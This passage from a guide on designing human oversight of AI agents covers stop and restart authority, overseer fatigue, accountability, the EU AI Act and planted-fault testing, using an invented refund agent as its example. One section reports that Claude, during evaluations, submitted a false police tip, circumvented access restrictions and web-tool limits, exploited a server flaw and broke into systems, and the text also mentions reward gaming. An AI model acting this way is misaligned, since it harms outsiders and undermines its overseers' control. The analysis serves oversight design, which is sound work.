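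The deadline matters because some cases wait much longer than the average. Even in the fast shared queue, where the average wait is 4.5 minutes, about one case in six would wait more than ten minutes. Under the ten-minute limit in *SARC*'s purchasing example, the software would refuse those orders before anyone had looked at them. Refusal is a sensible default for a large payment that can go out tomorrow, but a poor one for a customer whose heating has failed. For each kind of case, the team should choose the default and decide whether the agent may do other work while it waits.

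Whoever receives the cases also needs enough authority to finish most of them. If a reviewer has to ask finance about every goodwill payment, the customer waits in two queues. The retailer might let reviewers approve, refuse or change any refund up to 300 euros, and settle questions the policy leaves open as long as they record their reasons. They would escalate legal threats, suspected fraud and decisions that other teams would have to follow. Reviewers can mistype figures, so if they change an amount, the new payment should go through the same automatic checks as the old one, as *SARC* also requires.

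## Place override: who may stop, reverse and restart an agent

A reviewer with authority up to 300 euros can settle most hard refunds. But if the agent issues the same wrong refund five times in an hour, settling each one won't prevent more. Somebody has to stop the agent, get the money back and decide when it may run again.

Override therefore consists of four powers:

| Power | For the refund agent | Who should usually hold it | Main danger |
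|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one task | Block a single refund | Anyone who works with the agent | One customer waits |
| Stop the agent everywhere | Cut its access to payments in all 40 teams | Central unit, helped by automatic limits | 40 teams stand still for nothing |
| Reverse what it did | Reclaim money, correct records | Local team for single cases, central unit and finance for large batches | The correction causes new damage |
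| Allow a restart | Restore its access | Team manager after a local stop, a named person at the centre after a wide one | The fault starts again |

Between the first two powers is stopping the agent for one team, which each team should be able to do itself.

### Needless stops and late stops

Suppose that stopping one team's agent for an hour costs the invented retailer 120 euros in delays and extra work, and that a serious fault would cost it 2,400 euros in the same hour. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 5 percent (120 / 2,400). A clerk who is 90 percent sure that nothing is wrong should therefore still stop the agent.

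Stopping all 40 teams for an hour costs 4,800 euros but saves just 2,400 if one team has the fault. A company-wide stop therefore makes sense only when there is reason to think other teams are affected. A clerk rarely has such a reason, but the central unit can check the other teams' logs. Needless stops are also more expensive when they cover the whole company. If each of the 40 reviewers made one such hour-long stop a month, the retailer would lose 192,000 euros a month, compared with 4,800 if each reviewer could stop only one team.

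The central unit has to act quickly, though. A serious fault in all 40 teams loses the company 1,600 euros a minute. If a clerk needs ten minutes to persuade head office to stop the agent, the company loses 16,000 euros, more than three times the cost of a needless one-hour stop. When a clerk reports a fault that other teams may well share, the central unit should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

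### Many people stop, few restart

Suppose ten people can see a fault and each independently has a 30 percent chance of recognizing it within an hour. If any of them may stop the agent, the chance that somebody does is 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Letting any of them restart it is risky, because one person's mistake is enough to restart it too early. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly believing that the fault is gone, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

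US rules for offshore oil and gas work let more people stop work than restart it. Since 2013 they have required operators to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Others must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing. That person is on the facility, so an organization can limit who may restart work without moving the decision to head office.

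Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example of a widely shared right to stop, but restarting is quick and local. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which lights a lamp and calls the team leader. Jeffrey Liker explains in *The Toyota Way* (2004) that the line keeps moving until the car reaches the next workstation. If the team leader can't solve the problem by then, that segment of the line stops. The next segment can continue for seven to ten minutes because there are a few cars between segments.

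Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case reports that a worker at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. The others were in effect calls for help. Pulling the cord caused little disruption because help came within a minute and a stop affected only part of the factory.

"Many stop, few restart" can discourage people from stopping the agent. If only one person can restart it and that person is in meetings until four, a stop leaves the agent off until then. The retailer could let a team manager restart the agent after a local stop if the cause is known and the team has fixed it. After a wide stop, or when nobody knows the cause, a named person in the central unit, or their deputy, should decide.

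### Why people don't use the right to stop

On August 6, 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe. Every employee had the authority to stop work, but the unit kept running for more than two hours while crews looked for the source. Then the pipe ruptured, and the fire that followed sent smoke over the neighbourhood. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

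The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that employees at the refinery had become less willing to use their authority between 2008 and 2010. It said such programmes fail because people think someone higher up should decide, don't want to delay the work, or fear punishment. In a survey on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig shortly before the explosion that killed 11 people in April 2010, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal, according to The New York Times. The question was about reporting, and stopping work probably takes more courage.

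This evidence comes from accident investigations and a single factory, so it can't show how often people in general use a right to stop. But it casts doubt on whether granting the right on paper changes much.

A clerk also has reason to hesitate before stopping an AI agent, because doing so leaves a growing queue of impatient customers. The agent handles about 60 refunds an hour and a reviewer perhaps ten. The retailer should decide beforehand what happens to the waiting cases. It might tell customers that their refund will take a day longer, and have people handle only the urgent cases.

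Managers should also be suspicious if nobody ever stops the agent. Liker recounts that a manager at Toyota's Kentucky engine plant proudly reported a month without a shutdown. Fujio Cho, who ran Toyota's operations there, replied that the plant must be hiding its problems.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes of unintended trading. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had put new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. A setting in the new software activated old code, unused since 2003, on that server. The old code didn't register that customers' orders were complete, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

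Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the old code then started running on those too.

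Experts were already there, so moving them closer or giving them more knowledge of the work would hardly have helped. They tried to reverse a change before they had stopped the trading or understood the fault. Stopping first gives people time to find out which reversal is safe. Software could also have stopped the trading much sooner than people did. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

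The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars under a 2010 rule that already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 address stopping more directly, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must have access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does, so the people who profit from the trading are no longer the only ones with the power to stop it.

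A kill function can't take back completed trades. In Knight's case, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Knight's staff at least knew quickly that something was wrong. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

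The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed it two days later along with other incidents, some involving websites of federal, state and local agencies. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

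The people who designed the task had the earliest chance to prevent the false tip. An agent that acts on random web pages will eventually find a form that matters to somebody, and a rule against submitting forms would have covered this. Someone who read the run afterwards would probably have recognized the problem at once. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally had software review a sample of the others afterwards.

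The police could not easily have noticed, since an anonymous false tip looks much the same whoever sends it. Outsiders had also missed more serious incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into several organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that none of those organizations had detected it before being told (Fortune, 2026).

Searching all the records centrally is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins, but the scan took place months after the first one, too late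 to stop any of them.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings. A central stop makes sense here because the evaluations shared a fault. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The team behind one evaluation can rewrite its own task but can't retrain the model, and it can't know which other evaluations might produce the same behaviour. Stopping them all also made sense because pausing an evaluation mostly delays Anthropic's own work, while any harm from continuing falls on people outside the company.

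The stop also covered evaluations that had caused no trouble, and some abilities are hard to test without the live internet, so the conditions for restarting matter. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that access will stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, which leaves a lot to judgement.

Anthropic had used more specific conditions earlier in the year. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and each one that needed fixing had to pass a new review before it could be used again. In the summer the company paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations until it had built software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The software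 also looks for unexpected internet access, but it might not have caught the false tip, because visiting websites was part of the task.

### What makes an override real

An organization can write "the team may stop the agent at any time" into a policy without anyone being able to do it. Some laws require that people can intervene, but practical arrangements decide whether they actually can:

- *Access rights.* The person who may stop the agent needs a login that works and a control they can find. It should cut the agent's access to its tools from outside. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, since a persistent agent may treat the instruction as one more obstacle.
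- *A known effect on half-finished work.* If the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment, it may pay again after the restart. Somebody has to know which cases were open, and check them first.
- *A way to undo.* In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. It could do this because it had saved an earlier version. A retailer similarly needs old versions of the agent's instructions and a record of every change the agent makes.
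- *Someone on duty.* An agent that works at night needs a person who can stop it at night, or a limit that stops it automatically. If neither is affordable, the agent should only prepare payments at night and leave them for the morning.
- *No penalty for using it in good faith.* Managers should expect needless stops and thank people for them. If a stopped agent lowers the team's monthly score, the team is paying a penalty whatever the policy promises.

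The organization also needs to decide how much one person may undo. A clerk who knows the customer can safely cancel one refund. Reclaiming 400 payments at once could take money from people who were entitled to it, so the central unit should try the correction on a few cases first and have finance check them.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed by anyone, such as deleting a file that has no backup, sending a customer's medical details to the wrong address or making a false statement to the police. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, a software package that gave Claude access to another company's credentials was online for about an hour, and Fortune reported that 15 real systems installed it in that time.

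Such actions need review before they take effect, either by a person or by a check that blocks them until a person has reviewed them. Review matters most when the harm falls on outsiders, who haven't agreed to the risk and often can't tell that an agent caused it. It is less clear whether refunds belong in this group. The retailer can legally reclaim a wrong payment, but it may recover little if the customer has spent the money, and pursuing 40 euros can cost more than it brings in. That is another reason to require approval only above a fixed amount.

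Holding payments and emails for a while before sending them keeps them reversible and also loosens tight coupling. The delay helps only if somebody reviews them during that time, and it doesn't help with faults that take weeks to appear.

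## Design the overseer's job and name who is responsible

A reviewer can have the right login, a working stop control and saved copies of the agent's old instructions, and still miss most of the agent's faults. The job may be too dull for anyone to concentrate on, or it may have taken away the practice needed to recognize a bad decision. Moving the job between head office and the local team won't fix either problem.

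### Watching and taking over

Writing about industrial plants and cockpits in 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. People are usually left to monitor whether the automation is working and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't.

Taking over from an automated system gets harder the less often a person does it. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have lost this skill. They also have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running, and they have no feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a person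 answering an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

*Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) gives the crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors in a thunderstorm, the flight computers switched to a mode that required manual flying, and the pilots couldn't work out what was happening.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Software therefore has to raise the alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Calling the supervisor may not help either, since a supervisor who never practises loses the skill too. This loss of skill applies at least as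 much to a central unit that receives difficult cases from forty teams.

Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated process "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice with real faults.

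Refund review differs from watching a control panel. One in 50 of the invented retailer's refunds is wrong, so reviewers do have errors to find, and the work depends more on judgement than on fast manual responses. The half-hour limit is therefore only a rough warning for reviewers. Her argument about knowledge applies better to refund review. People remember what they use, and they learn by finding out whether they were right. The retailer's first reviewers can draw on their experience of deciding refunds themselves, but a reviewer who joins after the agent has taken over has no such experience.

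### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and strengthen it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do their own work and also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe, with far more to read than they have time for. They get tired and start approving steps because the explanation reads well.

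They also describe a feedback loop that can arise without any developer intending it. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which makes careful checking even less likely.

The evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other people's research and presents no new data on people overseeing agents. Much of that research is about people who use AI to do a task. For example, one early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but we can infer little from that about a clerk who checks refunds. The evidence closest to agents comes from developers' complaints and from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi took part in both those interviews and the fruit-fly laboratory study,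 so those two sources are not fully independent.

There is decent evidence that people get less careful during a long session, and Anthropic's test of permission prompts also suggests this. It is also very plausible that people lose skill when they stop doing the work. There is hardly any evidence that overseeing an agent does any other lasting damage. A break can cure tiredness, but people can regain a lost skill only by doing the work.

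Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorize. They add that agents are changing faster than research on their users can follow. Some adaptation is still possible, since a clerk who has worked with the same agent for a year has probably learned something about how it behaves, although a new model may make that knowledge out of date.

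Their proposals for employers are mostly sensible whoever is right about lasting damage. They suggest measures such as enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, rotation between work with and without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also warn that tracking how long reviewers spend on each case is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

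### Twelve people check an AI's grading

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines what overseeing AI feels like. It draws on four workshops with three people each. The participants came from computer science and psychology. All of them had graded student tests, but none had used AI to do it.

Each person had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed their approach, and in a second session they designed a better interface on paper.

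Most participants graded the tests again themselves and compared their marks with the AI's. They knew their job was to oversee, but the layout looked like an exam, so they graded out of habit. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Bainbridge had mentioned an earlier study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

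Faas and colleagues compared what they heard with a general model of good work, which covers stimulation, mastery, autonomy, relations with other people and tolerable demands:

- *Variety.* Rechecking straightforward answers was tiring. Participants preferred borderline, extreme or odd ones.
- *Autonomy.* They could choose their own method, but this didn't make the work satisfying, because they weren't sure what they were responsible for. Two groups left out the "accept" button for single tests so that nobody would feel obliged to grade them all.
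- *Feedback.* Most wanted to see their progress. The researchers suggest also showing overseers what their work changed, such as how many students passed because of it.
- *Meaning.* One participant set out to save students from failing through an AI error and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. Another, who mostly took points away, felt bad about it.

Participants also wanted to talk to other overseers. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for the strangest answers. The retailer's fault log could serve a similar purpose if reviewers are allowed to add odd cases and discuss them.

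The 12 participants were aged 20 to 32 and did the job for 20 minutes, so the study can't show how anyone would feel after six months. It also didn't measure how many wrong grades they caught, and a satisfying way of working may miss errors. A participant who looks only for students with too few points will miss everyone with too many. Similarly, a refund reviewer who likes helping customers might find every wrongly refused refund but overlook those wrongly paid. The retailer should therefore decide which cases need checking and let the reviewer choose the order and method.

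### A full-time overseer or part of a wider job

Faas and colleagues suggest combining dull oversight with other tasks. A local worker can do this more easily than a specialist at head office, but loses something in return:

| | Full-time central overseer | Local worker who also oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Sees many agent faults, but loses touch with customers and products | Keeps knowledge of the work by doing it, but rarely sees a serious agent fault |
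| Fatigue | Watches or reviews all day | Has more variety, but also more interruptions |
| Independence | Doesn't depend on the team's output | Benefits when the agent's work goes through quickly |
| Workload | Has protected time, and can work in shifts | Tends to put oversight off when customers are waiting |

No known study compares these two oversight jobs for AI agents, so the table is based on inference. The best-supported entry is the local worker's advantage in skill, which fits the machine-operator studies. That advantage disappears if the agent takes over all the work and the local worker only reviews it.

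The local worker's main weakness as an overseer is a lack of independence. Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to separate roles so that nobody oversees output they benefit from. Applying this strictly would rule out much local review. A company could instead take review out of the worker's output target and have another team check a sample.

The retailer currently has one full-time reviewer in each team. It could divide those hours among four clerks, who would each review for a little under two hours a day and spend the rest on exchanges, complaints and other customer work. The clerks could also decide 25 of the day's 500 refunds from scratch, without the agent. At six minutes each, these would take two and a half hours, or less than 40 minutes per clerk. This applies Bainbridge's hands-on period to office work and makes the regrading that frustrated the workshop participants useful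 as practice.

One drawback is that each of the four people sees only a quarter of the faults and so takes longer to recognize a pattern, though the shared log helps. The retailer also has to train four people instead of one.

Central specialists need a similar arrangement for different reasons. They could spend a day every two weeks handling customers in one of the teams, and clerks could join the central unit for six months at a time. If a company has only two specialists and can't spare them, it should at least leave judgements about customers to the teams.

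### How many agents can one person supervise?

Managers will want a number, but no known study has measured how many AI agents one person can supervise well. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit:

Maximum number of agents = (T + I) / I

T is how long an agent works before it needs attention, and I is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent works for 27 minutes and its result takes three minutes to check, one person can supervise at most ten agents. If the person also needs two minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, I rises to five minutes and the limit falls to six.

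Nobody should plan to reach the limit, because it leaves no time for breaks or anything unexpected. Suppose one of the ten agents goes badly wrong and takes up an hour of the overseer's time. If the other nine wait for approval, the company loses some time, but if they carry on, they finish about 20 more pieces of work that nobody has checked. Whether agents wait therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. Managers will soon hear about delays caused by waiting, but unchecked work is easy to miss.

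The number of agents is also a poor measure of workload. The retailer's team has a single refund agent, yet one reviewer can't keep up with its 500 decisions a day. Ten agents that each write one market report a week would be much less work to review. It makes more sense to limit how many decisions a person has to judge in an hour, based on how long a careful check takes. Without such a limit, people may approve more without comment, as the code reviewers in the study by He and colleagues did.

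### Blame without power

Suppose the retailer makes its reviewer click "approve" on all 500 refunds. The reviewer can't read them all properly and misses a wrong payment of 3,000 euros. The record shows who approved the payment, but not who decided that one person could check 500 refunds a day or who wrote the instruction that misled the agent. An investigator who starts from the record will probably blame the reviewer, and the company may then leave the workload and the instruction unchanged.

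Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility "but not the agency" to prevent harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Grote and colleagues offer a theory of how to avoid this. In their terms, people have *control* when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. They have *accountability* when they must explain their conduct to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Control lets people prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to do so.

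A mismatch between control and accountability can cause problems in two ways. The reviewer with 500 refunds is motivated to prevent harm but can't do much. A manager who sets the caseload and never has to answer for it could prevent the harm but has little reason to. The two problems often occur together, because people with control may pass the accountability to someone who has no control.

Who should be accountable for an AI system's results depends on how far the system learns and adapts by itself. If users can understand and correct it, they can reasonably be held accountable, provided that its developers have given them the means to do so. If only the developers can still influence it, they are accountable, and they might stop it from learning further or restrict it to situations they have tested. If even the developers have lost most of their control, senior management must be accountable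 because it chose to go ahead.

The theory is persuasive, but Grote and colleagues don't test it. They do cite research in which accountability caused less stress for people who had more control over their own work. They also cite a finding that accountability reduces biased decisions only if people understand the bias. Threatening a reviewer with consequences for careless approvals is thus unlikely to help unless the reviewer knows how such approvals come about. The theory also deals mainly with developers and users in separate organizations. Applied inside the retailer, it might look like this:

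| Person | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The cases they have time to read | Careful decisions on those cases, and reporting what they notice |
| Team manager | The team's instructions and each clerk's caseload | Gaps in the instructions, and a caseload that leaves no time to check |
| Head of the central unit | Model versions, permissions and common instructions | Faults that these cause in many teams |
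| Senior management | Whether to use the agent, and the budget for oversight | Harm that nobody below had the means to prevent |

The retailer should name a person in each row of the table, and a deputy to cover holidays. People will naturally try to get more control and less accountability, so they should agree on the table before anything goes wrong. If the clerks say they can properly check only 60 cases a day, the manager has to reduce the caseload or accept responsibility for the rest.

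### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives sifting job applications and managing staff performance as examples of high-risk purposes, so if the retailer used an AI system to score its reviewers, that system might be high-risk even if the refund agent isn't. According to Data Protection Report's account of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines aren't binding, and further ones on the duties of suppliers and users are still to come.

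Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
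- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The two could sit in the same office, since the article doesn't specify where they should work.

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's online text, requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organization must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

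These duties leave open whether oversight should be local or central. Article 26 explicitly preserves an organization's freedom to organize its own resources, but the organization must carry out the oversight measures that the supplier specifies, which could narrow the choice. Requiring overseers to have authority seems to rule out one common arrangement, in which a company names a clerk as the overseer but only lets the clerk email head office. A company could still have local staff override single decisions and a central unit suspend the system, as long as both have the training and authority for their part.

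None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

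Singapore's framework deals with agents specifically, but it is guidance rather than law. It allows either an individual user or a department to authorize an agent's actions, so it leaves the choice between local and central oversight about as open as the EU does. A company that chooses the department must still decide who in it is responsible for responding when the agent goes wrong at night.

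## Test whether the arrangement works

A company can assign someone to respond at three in the morning without knowing whether that person would notice a problem. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, but the figures companies already have tend not to measure this.

Approval rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. If ten of a team's 500 daily refunds at the invented retailer are wrong, a reviewer who rejects ten at random will have the same 98 percent approval rate as one who rejects the ten wrong ones, but will catch a wrong one only about once a week. Counting reviewers doesn't help much either, since two people who miss the same faults catch no more than one person would. A log contains only what somebody noticed, so an empty one could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that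 nobody looked.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, so a company that asked its staff for their opinion would probably buy it, even though it did not make people meaningfully more accurate.

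### Five better measures

| Measure | How the retailer could calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of deliberately planted faults that somebody catches | Reviewers who reject nearly everything score well, unless the retailer also counts the good refunds they reject |
| Time to detection and to correction | Hours until somebody notices a fault, and until somebody has corrected it and its cause | Faults that nobody finds drop out of the average |
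| Escalations that needed a person | Share in which the receiver changed the agent's proposal or settled an open question | A very high share may mean that the agent asks too rarely |
| Needless stops | Stops after which nobody found a fault, and what they cost | Zero may mean that people are afraid to stop the agent |
| Harm that got through | Losses from faults that passed every check, sorted by severity | Customers complain about refusals, but rarely about overpayments |

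Response time is most useful when measured in stages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divides it into the time from the agent's action to an alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so a faster monitor would have saved 15 minutes at most.

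The most important measure is the harm that oversight missed, and the retailer has to search for it. Someone could re-examine 1,000 paid refunds chosen at random from all 40 teams. If ten are wrong, about 1 percent of all paid refunds are wrong, or some 200 a day across the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording how severe each defect was and whether people found it during review, between review and use, or only after use.

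### Planted faults at airports and in hospitals

To calculate a catch rate, an organization has to know how many faults there were, including those everyone missed. It knows this for faults it planted itself.

Many airports project pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener spots them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who did better on the projected images also found more of the real items. On average they found 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than for the projected images. Planted faults are therefore better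 for comparing two oversight arrangements, or tracking one over time, than for estimating how many real faults people catch.

The setting of a test makes a large difference to its results. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in a study session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

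Evans and colleagues think people miss more when there is seldom anything to find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment that supports this. People missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared in half of trials, 16 percent when they appeared in one trial in ten, and 30 percent when they appeared in one in a hundred. The radiologists' two settings differed in other ways too, but a company that tests its reviewers in training sessions full of faults will probably overestimate how many they catch in normal work.

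Pistillo and colleagues found no published test that planted faults to check the people who review agents' work inside AI companies, although outsiders have tested those companies' automated monitors this way.

### How to run the test

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has slipped fake cases into its own work since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that by the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 of them and recognized only 51 as fakes. The retailer could do something similar:

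1. *Choose the faults.* They should come from the control table and from the agent's real mistakes, and someone who knows the work should confirm the right answer beforehand. At Houston, the unexpected results came from badly prepared samples rather than from the analysis. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses the agent's own faults and faults from elsewhere. If the reviewer misses 40 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second, a test that used only invented faults would halve the apparent miss rate.
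2. *Make them look ordinary.* Houston's analysts recognized some fakes because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar", and although she had never examined it, she was right that the case was a fake. An invented customer likewise needs an order history and some spelling mistakes. Small flaws needn't ruin the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one airport image in six looked artificial, but estimated that fixing the flaw that mattered would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.
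3. *Add correct cases.* These show whether a reviewer can tell good refunds from bad ones or just rejects a lot of them.
4. *Prevent any real effect.* The payment tool must refuse a planted refund whatever the reviewer decides, and somebody should test this block first. The case must also stay out of the accounts and out of anything the agent will later read. Houston kept its fake fingerprints and DNA profiles out of the national databases, and told the police officers whose names it had borrowed. The retailer should reveal a planted case as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that nobody spends the afternoon looking for an invented customer.
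5. *Keep them rare.* Houston aims for about 5 percent of its casework. One planted refund a day would raise the number of wrong refunds in a team from ten to 11, which nobody is likely to notice.
6. *Count the cases that nobody opened.* If a reviewer opens 100 of the 500 refunds at random and recognizes 80 percent of the wrong ones among them, the arrangement catches only 16 percent.

Test results should count undecided cases separately. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of Houston's fake cases, in which examiners had to say whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners reached no wrong conclusions, but they judged about 40 percent of their comparisons inconclusive. This was often the right answer, because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. A refund reviewer who escalates every doubtful case could also make no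 errors while deciding very few cases.

### Treat the reviewers fairly

Staff should know that planted cases exist and what the company will do with the results, but not when the cases will appear. The radiologists in the mammogram study had all given written consent. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a fake and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts have to explain how they recognized the fake, which helps the laboratory make more convincing ones.

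The retailer shouldn't use a handful of planted faults to judge individuals. A clerk who catches six out of ten could easily have a true catch rate of 30 to 80 percent. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a first indication of who was better. For scores with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended standard would have required more than 200 images on average. Results for a whole team or arrangement are more reliable, and more useful if the caseload is the problem.

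Whoever plants the faults should report to neither the local team nor the central unit, because both have an interest in the result. Houston's quality division reports directly to senior management. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, which is a lot for a small company. One person could still plant a case or two a week, but would need much longer to get useful results.

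### A trial of local against central review

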